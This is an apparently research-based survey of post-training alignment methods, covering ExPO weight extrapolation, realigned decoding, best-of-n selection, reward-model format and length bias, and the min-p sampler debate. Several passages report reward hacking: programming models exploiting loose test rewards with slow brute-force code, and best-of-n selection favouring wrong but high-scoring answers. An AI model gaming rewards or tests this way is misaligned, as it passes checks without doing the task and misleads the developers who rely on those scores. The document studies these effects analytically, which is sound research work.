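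The 40% model was the exception. It began with better scores than the 20% model but gained much less. Even a small α made its answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Zheng, Wang and colleagues conclude that further training had taught the model to write long answers whether or not they were better, and that extrapolation amplified this along with everything else it had learned. The training data could teach this, since UltraFeedback's preferred answers average 319 tokens and its rejected ones 277.

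### Amplified length

To test this explanation, the researchers added a length bias to the training data. They sorted UltraFeedback so that the comparisons with the largest difference in length came first, then trained on the first 10%, 20% or 40%. With 10% and 20%, the biased models earned higher rewards than the ordinary ones before extrapolation and lower rewards after it. The best value of α fell from 8.0 to 0.2 with 10% of the data and from 2.5 to 0.4 with 20%. Extrapolating the biased 40% model brought no improvement.

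This is good evidence that the direction of Δ matters, and that a model's score before extrapolation is a weak indicator of that direction. It is also a reason to be cautious about reward scores, since training on the most lopsided comparisons first was enough to raise them.

A second set of experiments varied the training settings for the 20% model. The table gives the reward model's scores for answers to the held-out instructions, along with the average answer length in tokens.

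| Change to the training | Reward before | Length before | Best α | Reward after | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.37 | 294 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| Two passes over the data | 4.93 | 338 | 0.3 | 5.06 | 362 |
| Three passes | 4.47 | 323 | none | – | – |
| Double learning rate | 5.20 | 374 | 0.5 | 5.54 | 495 |
| Quadruple learning rate | 5.33 | 365 | 0.4 | 5.52 | 434 |
| AdaGrad optimizer | 3.42 | 246 | 15.0 | 6.25 | 603 |
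| RMSprop optimizer | 4.88 | 344 | 0.4 | 5.08 | 381 |

Training for longer or at a higher learning rate raised the reward before extrapolation but lowered it afterwards. Zheng, Wang and colleagues again attribute the drop to length bias, because these models already wrote longer answers than the default model before extrapolation.

The reported results make this hard to accept as the whole explanation. The models that gained most from extrapolation ended up writing the longest answers. Answers from the default model, which gave the 21.3% result, nearly doubled from 294 tokens to 567. Across all 13 entries in the table, extrapolated or not, ranking the models by length gives almost the same order as ranking them by reward (rank correlation 0.97). For instance, a model trained at the quadruple learning rate writes 365 tokens and scores 5.33 without extrapolation, while the two-pass model writes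 362 tokens and scores 5.06 with it.

So the reward scores don't distinguish a cleaner direction from one that leaves more room for longer answers. Longer answers may be better, and the 20% model's length-controlled win rate did rise by 8.4 points. But the same reward model was used to choose α. If its scores partly track length, the procedure partly searches for the α that produces the longest answers the reward model doesn't penalize.

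Zheng, Wang and colleagues also extrapolated 14 models trained with seven alternatives to standard DPO, and 13 earned higher rewards, with gains of 0.02 to 0.71. The two models trained with R-DPO, a variant that penalizes length, gained 0.20 and 0.39. These are reward scores on UltraFeedback, not benchmark results, so the same caution applies. They are stronger evidence that the method can be used on many kinds of model than that it improves them.

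There are independent reasons to expect that moving a model's weights further in DPO's direction will lengthen its answers. A DPO-trained model defines an implicit reward, based on how much more probable it makes an answer than the reference model does. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that this reward has little or no length bias on answers like those in the training data. On new answers written by the trained model, however, length explained 30–46% of the reward's variance. Extrapolation takes a model further from its training data, towards answers on which the bias is strong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts a related finding that summaries became far longer when decoding searched harder for answers to which a fixed DPO model assigns high probability, which amounts to searching for a high implicit reward.

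It is less clear that a short training run gives a direction with less length bias. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained to stay closer to the reference model relied more on length. It suggests that a model with little room to change learns the simplest feature first. By that reasoning, the first 20% of training should contain more length bias, not less. The comparison is indirect, however, because the paper's result comes from varying the penalty for moving away from the reference model, not the amount of training data.

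*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated output probabilities instead of weights. Raw win rates also rose more than length-controlled win rates for three of four models.

### Costs, failures and missing evidence

ExPO's effect on tests with answer keys is small. In the early version of the paper, the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, rose slightly overall. This suggests that extrapolation does little damage, but also that the higher win rates don't reflect a broad gain in ability.

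A nearly flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. The newest version of the paper reports that in most cases ExPO amplifies the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities that often accompanies preference training. In the experiments with partial data, DPO raised scores on TruthfulQA and lowered them on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, and extrapolation moved each score further in the same direction. The effect was usually smaller for the twelve released models, which also had smaller values of α. Some of the apparent tax may come from the format of the tests, which differs from the one these chat models were trained to handle. Still, the formula predicts this amplification, since Δ contains every change that preference training made.

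Extrapolation fails on some models. When Zheng, Wang and colleagues replaced the SFT checkpoint with a base model and the preference-trained model with an SFT model, extrapolation usually brought no improvement. Sometimes the resulting model failed to end its answers or misplaced formatting markers. They suspect that supervised fine-tuning adds new knowledge and changes the weights too much for a first-order argument to hold. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025), however, reports that extrapolating SFT models does work. The outcome may depend on the length and learning rate of the fine-tuning. Storm-7B, which had been through three rounds of DPO, collapsed even at α = 0.1, probably because it had already overfitted its reward model.

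The method also requires the preference-trained model to have started from the SFT checkpoint used to compute Δ. The difference between two separately tuned models mixes what each of them learned, so extrapolating along it may not help. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports this problem in a system that generates test scenarios rather than in a chatbot. Extrapolating along the line between a version tuned for realism and one tuned for difficulty quickly made the system unstable. Adding multiples of the weight change from each tuning was much more stable.

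The most important gap in Zheng, Wang and colleagues' evidence is the lack of human votes on extrapolated answers, since Ω stands for human preference in their argument. GPT-4 judges both benchmarks and also labelled the preference data used to train the Zephyr models. For those models, ExPO amplifies what they learned from GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 then scores the result. For the prompts that Hu and colleagues tested, human votes on answers of similar length showed that people liked part of the change the prompts produced. The same test on InternLM2 20B and Tülu 2 70B, before and after extrapolation, would show whether their length-controlled gains of 2.4 and 4.5 points reflect human preference. Rescoring the answers with a judge from another developer would be a cheaper first step.

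### Extrapolation with checkable rewards

Later work has mostly moved from preference training to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right. This makes extrapolation easier to evaluate, because a judge's taste can't affect the accuracy score.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, saved models throughout RLVR training and fitted a straight line to each weight's path. For over 70% of the weights, the line explained more than 70% of the variation (R² above 0.7). With supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, R² was typically around 0.4. This is consistent with ExPO's trouble with SFT models, since extrapolating in a straight line is likely to be inaccurate when the weights have not followed one.

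Their explanation differs from the one in the ExPO paper, which relies on the changes to the weights being small. Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same straight paths among weights that had changed by more than 5%, and in a run with ten times the usual learning rate, even though that run damaged the model's accuracy. They attribute the straightness to noise. RLVR gives every token in an answer the same credit, based only on whether the final result is right. Most of the resulting updates cancel out, leaving a steady drift towards the most common features of successful answers.

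A preference label is also a single judgment of a whole answer, so the explanation might apply to DPO, but the experiments didn't test that. Even along a straight path, the model may not keep improving. In the run with the high learning rate, the weights moved in straight lines, but the model got worse.

Weight extrapolation matched the accuracy of ordinary training on mathematics and coding tests while cutting training time by a factor of 6.1. Ordinary training resumed at intervals to correct the direction of the extrapolation. Matching a longer training run is a real gain on tests with known answers, though it is a more modest claim than beating one.

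The corrections seem to be necessary. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) estimated a direction from the first 75 steps of training a small mathematics model and extrapolated from it without using later steps. Over the prediction period, the similarity between the predicted and actual directions fell from 0.72 to 0.35, where 1 means the same direction. By step 500, the predicted change in the weights was 2.7 times as large as the actual change. A direction that is roughly right at first can therefore be largely wrong several hundred steps later, which is a reason to distrust large values of α even when a benchmark score goes up.

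### Differences between models as a diagnostic

Extrapolation exaggerates whatever a training run taught a model, so it can also help reveal what the model learned. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) from Meta use it to study reward hacking, where a model exploits errors in its reward. They trained copies of one SFT checkpoint to solve programming problems. A strict reward required each program to pass every test. A loose reward used only the tests with small inputs, so slow, brute-force programs could also pass.

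The difference in weights between a loosely and a strictly trained model gives a direction that leads to slower programs. Moving the weights past the strict model, away from the loose one, made the programs faster. On 141 problems that both the strict model and an extrapolated one solved, the extrapolated model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. They ran 1.30 times as fast on the problems where the strict model's program took more than a second. Moving the weights the other way produced more programs that ran out of time or memory.

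The share of hard problems solved hardly changed over a wide range of settings, which extended past each model by half the distance between the two. The kind of failure did change, as fewer programs ran out of time and more gave wrong answers. The set of solved problems also changed, with 24.4% of the hard problems solved at every setting, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some. A nearly flat score, like ExPO's on the Open LLM Leaderboard, can therefore hide a good deal of change. At extreme settings, the models kept generating text until they reached their token limit, and the score fell.

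The direction was informative because the two models differed in only one respect. ExPO's Δ, by contrast, mixes accuracy, tone, formatting, length and anything else that preference training affected. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard such a mixture is to interpret. The researchers measured how DPO had changed the output probabilities of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to change in the same way. This isn't a training-free gain, but it isolates the effect of the difference between two models.

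The small model's Arena-Hard score had risen only from 2.4 to 4.0, but the large model's rose from 39.7 to 49.6, and its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 30.7% to 47.0%. With ordinary DPO, the large model scored 39.3 on Arena-Hard. Even the difference from a half-billion-parameter model that DPO had not improved raised the large model's score to 45.0. Zhu, He and colleagues say they can't explain the amplification.

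The difference between the small models probably didn't add any knowledge of the questions' subjects to the large one. The large model's scores on two tests of general knowledge and two of school mathematics changed by about one point at most, although its TruthfulQA score rose from 41 to 47. The difference more likely changed how the model answers, which either makes better use of its existing knowledge or raises the judge's scores regardless. Most of the AlpacaEval gain remains after controlling for length, so length alone doesn't explain it, but tone and formatting could.

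The method from the programming study could help separate these possibilities. Zheng, Wang and colleagues already trained the kind of model pair it requires when they put a length bias into UltraFeedback. They started two models from the same SFT checkpoint and trained one on randomly chosen comparisons and the other on those with the largest differences in length. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's would give an approximate direction for length bias. Removing that direction from an extrapolated model and having people compare its answers with the original model's would show how much of ExPO's gain remains, without relying on a regression to correct for length.

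## Realigned decoding and best-of-n sampling

ExPO changes a model's weights once, before the model answers anything. Other methods leave the weights alone and change how the model produces each answer. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) combine the probabilities of the SFT checkpoint with those of the preference-trained model, which they call the aligned model. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method in which the model generates n answers and a reward model picks one.

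### Changing the KL penalty after training

Preference training penalizes a model for drifting from its SFT checkpoint, and the usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) · log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*)].

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

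RLHF looks for the model that maximizes E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT), where *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

π_β(*y* | *x*) = π_SFT(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*),

where Z(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β gives the reward more influence.

Suppose a developer has trained a model with penalty β and wants to know what the weaker or stronger penalty β/λ would have produced. The new penalty replaces exp(*r*/β) with exp(λ*r*/β), which is the old factor raised to the power λ. The developer doesn't need the reward to calculate that factor, because the solution above implies that it equals Z(*x*) times the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Substituting it gives

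π_λ(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_SFT(*y* | *x*) · [π_β(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*)]^λ,

after which one rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0 this is the SFT checkpoint, at λ = 1 it is the aligned model, and at λ = 2 it is the model that half the penalty would have produced. The equivalence is exact only for ideal solutions, which real training approaches but doesn't reach.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The SFT checkpoint gives each answer half the time, and the aligned model gives the first 70% of the time. The ratios of the aligned model's probabilities to the SFT checkpoint's are then 1.4 and 0.6. For λ = 2, squaring these ratios and multiplying by the SFT probability of 0.5 gives 0.98 and 0.18, which rescale to about 84% and 16%. For λ = 0.5, the ratios are square-rooted instead of squared.

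| λ | First answer | Second answer | KL from SFT (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 0.26 |

In the example, the KL divergence grows much faster than the share of the first answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and the share follows nearly the same pattern here.

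Like ExPO, the formula amplifies every change that training made. Suppose training made accurate answers 1.2 times as likely relative to inaccurate ones, and long answers twice as likely relative to short ones. At λ = 2, these factors become 1.44 and 4. The larger change grows more, whether or not it was intended.

No computer can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so in practice the method applies the formula to one token at a time. Realigned decoding combines the two models' logits, their scores for each possible next token, and converts the result to probabilities with the softmax function:

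softmax[*h*_SFT + λ(*h*_β − *h*_SFT)],

where *h*_SFT and *h*_β are the logits of the SFT checkpoint and the aligned model. This has the same form as ExPO, with logits in place of weights and λ in place of 1 + α. It doubles the time and memory needed, because both models have to run.

The token-by-token version doesn't account for what can follow each token. Suppose the SFT checkpoint and the aligned model both start half their answers with "Yes" and half with "No", and "No" has only one continuation. "Yes" has a good continuation and a bad one. After "Yes", the SFT checkpoint produces the two equally often, while the aligned model produces the good one 90% of the time. At λ = 2, the exact formula starts 62% of answers with "Yes", because "Yes" can lead to the good continuation. The token-by-token version still starts 50% of answers with "Yes", because the two models give the first token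 the same probabilities.

### Higher λ in text and images

In one experiment, Liu, Guo and colleagues rewarded a small summarization model only for keeping its summaries within a narrow length range. As λ rose, the realigned model earned more reward, as did models retrained with the corresponding penalties. But PaLM 2, a Google model used as the judge, chose the summaries over those of the SFT checkpoint less and less often. A model can earn this reward by copying the start of the article and stopping at the right length.

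The results were better with a reward model trained on comparisons of summaries. Values of λ above 1 raised the win rate over the aligned model, and retraining with weaker penalties confirmed the improvement, so the original penalty had been too strong. PaLM 2 was again the only judge. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, human raters found that summaries improved at first and then got worse as the KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint increased. Liu, Guo and colleagues give their own results by penalty strength and don't report the divergence.

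They also trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. At very low λ, the model added a claim about low-income borrowers that wasn't in the list. At λ = 2 it kept to the arguments, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. This is a single published example, but in it the model's adherence to the source goes from too weak to too strong as λ increases.

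The most informative test used Zephyr 7B beta, one of the twelve models in the ExPO experiments. Its MT-Bench score was already near its maximum at λ = 1, which is consistent with the search for α choosing the smallest available value for this model. The score was almost as good at λ = 0.5, so the researchers retrained the model with twice the original penalty.

| Version of Zephyr 7B | MT-Bench | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
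|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | – | 36.5 | 43.6 |
| Original penalty | 7.37 | 12.7 | 57.5 |
| Twice the penalty | 7.23 | 30.0 | 54.7 |

The stronger penalty reversed 73% of the drop in mathematics score that preference training had caused. The MT-Bench score fell by 0.14, which is less than its rough standard error. Some of the drop in mathematics may be due to the test's format, but a developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have had no reason to choose the version with the stronger penalty.

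*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh et al., 2026) adapts the method to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. Each step draws from a normal distribution, and the formula combines the SFT and aligned distributions into another normal distribution, so no approximation is needed within a step. For λ between 0 and 1, the results closely matched those of retrained models. Above 1, the images looked worse and had artefacts like those of models trained with too weak a penalty.

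Setting λ = 4 on a model trained with β = 2,000 lowered its average PickScore, a learned prediction of which images people prefer, from 0.2313 to 0.2243. A model retrained with the corresponding penalty scored 0.2273, so more than half of the drop comes from the weaker penalty itself and the rest from the approximation. The approximation's part is more likely caused by the combined distribution's mean moving too far than by an invalid variance. The paper warns that λ above 1 can make the variance invalid, but the formula leaves it unchanged for every λ when the two original variances are equal, as they are in the paper's basic setup.

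The method can also weaken the changes made by training. Manujith and colleagues took a model that had badly over-optimized its reward and used a small λ to imitate a model trained with a better-chosen penalty. The distance between the two models' images, by a standard measure, fell from 73.0 to 50.7. The small λ reduced the wanted changes as well as the unwanted ones.

### Keeping the best of n answers

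Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model's probabilities unchanged. The model generates n answers to the same prompt, with some randomness, and the user sees only the one that a reward model scores highest. If a model is right 10% of the time and a perfect checker picks the answer, the chance of success is 1 − 0.9^n, or 81% for n = 16. A reward model is not a perfect checker, but it can still help if it usually gives better answers higher scores. Best-of-n sampling requires more than a prompt does, because it takes n times as much computation and uses a reward model trained on preference data that may never have been used to train the tested model.

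One can work out how far this selection moves a model. Rank all the answers it might give to a prompt by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, while the best of n falls at position *u* with density *n u*^(*n*−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. The KL divergence between the two is

∫ *n u*^(*n*−1) · log(*n u*^(*n*−1)) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

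with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.24 for n = 512. It is an upper bound, because ties and repeated answers reduce the true divergence. In the 50/50 example, keeping the better of two answers gives a 75/25 split and a divergence of 0.13 nats.

So n has much the same role as λ. A larger n increases the reward but also the distance from the original model. Unlike realigned decoding, best-of-n can return only complete answers that the model wrote with its ordinary probabilities, which protects it from stray characters even when n is large. It can still select answers that the model would rarely give.

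AlpacaEval's March 2024 leaderboard, reproduced by Dubois and colleagues, lists two systems that used best-of-16.

| Entry | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samba-CoE-v0.2 | 21.8 | 27.6 | 1,469 |
| Samba-CoE-v0.2, best of 16 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 1,578 |
| Snorkel Mistral, best of 16 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 2,616 |

Samba's raw gain was 5.2 points and its length-controlled gain was 3.9, so 75% of the gain remained, or 66% in log-odds. That is well above the 49% average for ExPO, and Samba's answers grew by only 7%. If the two scores being compared are independent, the raw gain is about 2.4 standard errors and the length-controlled gain about 1.7. Length explains little of the improvement, but formatting could explain some of it.

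Snorkel's two scores differ only because one is corrected for length. This table has no Snorkel entry without best-of-16, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. In the ExPO experiments, a 7B Snorkel model scored 24.7% raw and 24.0% corrected before extrapolation. If it is the same model, selection added about 10 points to the raw score and 6 to the corrected score, but the two teams may have generated the answers with different settings.

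### Format bias in reward models

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much formatting affects reward models' preferences. The researchers collected answers that contained a feature such as bold type, then removed only that feature, giving 200 pairs for each feature. A model unaffected by formatting should prefer the formatted version about half the time. The table shows how often three reward models and GPT-4 Turbo preferred it, in percent.

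| Model | Bold type | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 |

All of them favor bold type, but they differ on emojis and links. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, but its preference for lists grew stronger. Removing a list or a link can also make an answer less useful, so bold type is the clearest test of format bias.

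These percentages don't show how large the bonus for formatting is. A reward model's scores are so precise that two answers rarely tie, so even a tiny bonus for bold type could make the bold answer win 98% of the pairs. In best-of-n, the bonus matters only if it is large compared with the differences in reward between the candidates.

To see how such a bias affects selection, the team trained reward models with a known amount of it. They removed every comparison that contained bold type or lists from the training data, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version was always preferred. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. In a separate test with the same share of list pairs, the preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5%.

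Llama-3-8B-Instruct then generated up to 256 answers to each of the AlpacaEval instructions and about 2,000 others. With a reward model biased towards both features, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% at n = 1 to 51.9% at n = 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The shares also rose with the reward model trained without biased pairs. Since that model showed almost no preference for lists in the paired test, part of the increase may come from better or more thorough answers that happen to contain lists.

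An increase of seven to nine points is modest for 256 attempts. Training against the same biased reward model had a much larger effect. Three rounds of DPO on fresh answers raised the share of an SFT model's answers with bold type from 0.4% to 26.9%, and the share with lists from 27.0% to 55.6%. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. The models had different starting points, but best-of-n is inherently limited because it can't select a bold answer if the model never writes one.

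Most of this bias can be removed. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues trained a reward model with separate outputs for quality and format, so that the format output can be discarded. The preference for bold type fell from 89.0% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Repeating Samba's best-of-16 run with such a reward model would be a good test of whether its 3.9-point gain depends on format bias.

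### When more candidates make answers worse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true quality of the selected answer can change as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Researchers usually call the second pattern over-optimization or reward hacking. The paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold.

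Raising n can start to hurt performance while n is still low. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree. In that experiment, performance got worse once n exceeded 16, the number that both AlpacaEval entries used.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline with questions that have known answers. They sampled up to 512 answers to each question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a small reward model called OASST to select one.

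| Test | Best accuracy at any n (%) | Accuracy at n = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 |

On GSM8K, two other small reward models produced the same rise and fall. For a question about the difference between two people's amounts of laundry, one of the highest-reward answers went through four numbered steps, made a mistake in the third and gave 50 pounds instead of 100. It also did not give the final number in the required format. For another question, a short, correct answer in the right format ranked 976th out of 1,000.

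The answer format probably matters a great deal here. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple choice, so 1.7% is worse than guessing, and many of the selected answers may have lacked a final answer that the grading program could read. Yu and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers, and they penalize answers for which the prediction is poor. With this penalty, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward gave 22.1%. Unlike a grading program, a judge on a preference benchmark might not penalize an answer that lacks a readable final line.

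*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains why selection can help with a few sampled answers and do harm with many. The selected answer is correct only if the best-scoring correct answer outscores the best-scoring wrong one. Going from one answer to two helps if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which depends mainly on the average score of each group. With many answers, the result depends on the highest scores in each group, so the group with more variable scores has an advantage.

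If the rewards follow normal distributions, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log *n*), where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Setting this equal for correct answers (*c*) and wrong ones (*w*) gives the approximate turning point,

*n** = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

provided that correct answers score higher on average and wrong ones vary more. Suppose correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, the turning point is about 7. If it is 1.3, the turning point is about 260. A developer would therefore have to know the spread of the scores quite precisely to choose n in advance.

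Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair, using six highly ranked reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, and wrong answers' scores often varied more, as the formula requires for accuracy to decline. With more samples, accuracy fell in some cases, but in others it levelled off or rose more slowly than with a perfect checker. Reward models stronger than OASST can therefore still lower accuracy, though they don't always.

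The team also estimates the turning point from the scores alone, by fitting two normal distributions to them and assuming the higher one belongs to the correct answers. Stopping there improved accuracy on the problems where selection had been reducing it. The method needs at least 32 answers before it can stop, more than either AlpacaEval entry used.

Yano and colleagues leave open-ended questions to future work. Best-of-n sampling could also select merely impressive answers over sound ones there, but AlpacaEval has no answer key to check them against. If the judge and the reward model both score bold type and long explanations highly, the win rate can keep rising with n after the answers start to get worse.

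## The min-p sampler and unequal tuning

Best-of-n sampling selects among finished answers, while a sampler is the rule a model uses to select each token as it writes. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a sampler called min-p and reported that it improved scores on reasoning and judged creative writing, as well as human ratings. The paper was the 18th-highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, which gave it an oral presentation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the data and ran new experiments. They concluded that the evidence doesn't show min-p to be better, and that samplers seem to perform about equally well when given the same amount of tuning.

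### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Temperature, written τ, controls how randomly the model chooses each token. It raises every token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Above 1, unlikely tokens become more probable and likely ones less so.

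High temperatures make text more varied, but they also shift probability to the thousands of tokens that would be wrong at any given point, which together can end up with most of it. Truncation removes such tokens before sampling. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the top token has a probability of 0.5 and the fraction is 0.1, min-p removes every token with a probability below 0.05.

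Suppose four sensible tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12% and 6%, and 700 poor ones share the other 7%, at 0.01% each.

| Temperature | Sampler | Sensible tokens kept | Poor tokens kept | Chance of a poor token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 4 | 700 | 7% |
| 1 | Top-p, 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | Min-p, 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Plain | 4 | 700 | 80% |
| 2 | Top-p, 0.9 | 4 | 613 | 77% |
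| 2 | Min-p, 0.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

At τ = 2, the top token falls to 8.0% and each poor token rises to 0.11%. Top-p now includes 613 poor tokens to reach its 90% threshold. Min-p's cutoff falls to 0.8%, still above 0.11%, so it keeps the same four tokens and draws them 39%, 28%, 19% and 14% of the time.

Min-p protects less as temperature rises. Temperature turns the ratio between two probabilities, *r*, into *r*^(1/τ), so a fraction of 0.1 at τ = 2 is equivalent to 0.1², or 0.01, on the original probabilities. At τ = 4 it is equivalent to 0.0001, and all 700 poor tokens can be sampled again. *Min-K Sampling* (2026), which proposes another sampler, lists min-p among the methods that are extremely sensitive to temperature.

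### Reasoning tests and judged stories

Nguyen and colleagues tested several models on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved.

| Sampler | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.9 | 84.8 | 75.2 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 80.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Min-p, 0.05 | 84.9 | 84.3 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 32.2 |

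Min-p scores higher than top-p at high temperatures, by margins far too large to be chance. But a user who wants correct answers would choose a low temperature, where the two samplers score almost the same. Across all temperatures, this model's best score was 85.1% with min-p and 84.9% with top-p.

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Mistral 7B scored 26.3% with min-p and 6.5% with top-p at τ = 2. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. Min-p probably helped the model to produce a readable answer at all, rather than to reason better.

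For creative writing, the paper used AlpacaEval's method with a different baseline. OpenChat 3.5, a small open model, generated answers with each sampler, and GPT-4 Turbo compared them with the same model's answers from plain sampling at τ = 1. Min-p won 52.0% of about 700 comparisons at τ = 1 and 56.5% at τ = 1.5, while top-p won 50.1% at τ = 1. Length doesn't explain min-p's best result, since its answers were slightly shorter than the baseline's and its length-controlled win rate was higher, at 58.1%.

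### The human ratings

In the first human study, 54 people rated the quality and diversity of short stories by Llama 3 70B on scales from 1 to 10. The study covered three temperatures and two settings of each truncation method, which the paper calls low and high diversity. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings" and supported this claim with a single significance test.

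Schaeffer and colleagues found that the public data also contained ratings for plain sampling. These made up a third of all scores, and the paper the reviewers saw didn't mention them. The re-analysis compared min-p with both alternatives in the high-diversity settings, using a separate one-sided test for each.

| Temperature | Rating | Plain | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 | *p*, min-p over plain | *p*, min-p over top-p |
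|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 7.96 | 7.67 | 8.02 | 0.370 | 0.023 |
| 1 | Diversity | 7.66 | 7.04 | 7.74 | 0.378 | 0.006 |
| 2 | Quality | 7.85 | 7.75 | 7.98 | 0.260 | 0.121 |
| 2 | Diversity | 7.57 | 7.66 | 7.96 | 0.034 | 0.078 |
| 3 | Quality | 6.83 | 7.11 | 7.57 | 0.001 | 0.025 |
| 3 | Diversity | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.66 | 0.201 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 tests favor min-p at the usual threshold of 0.05, but with that many tests, one can easily pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0042. Only min-p's advantage in quality over plain sampling at τ = 3 passes this lower threshold. No test passes if a threshold of 0.01 is corrected in the same way.

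The original test reached a different result because it pooled all the settings, including low-diversity ones in which top-p was set to 0.1. At 0.1, top-p keeps only the most likely token whenever that token's probability is at least 10%, so the three stories people saw were nearly alike. Top-p's diversity ratings at those settings were between 1.8 and 2.4, compared with 5.8 to 7.6 for min-p. A pooled average can therefore strongly favor min-p even if the two methods are close at sensible settings. Nguyen's team told the critics that the low-diversity settings were "quite experimental".

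The re-analysis doesn't show that the samplers are equal. Min-p has the highest average in all six rows of the table, and a test may fail to find a difference because it has too little data. Both sides' tests account for variation between readers but not for luck in which stories the model wrote, because every participant read the same three stories for each sampler and setting. Plain sampling has no diversity setting, but the study rated it twice, once alongside each of the two diversity settings. At τ = 1, its quality scores were 7.55 and 7.96, and its diversity scores were 7.08 and 7.66. Those gaps are larger than most of min-p's leads.

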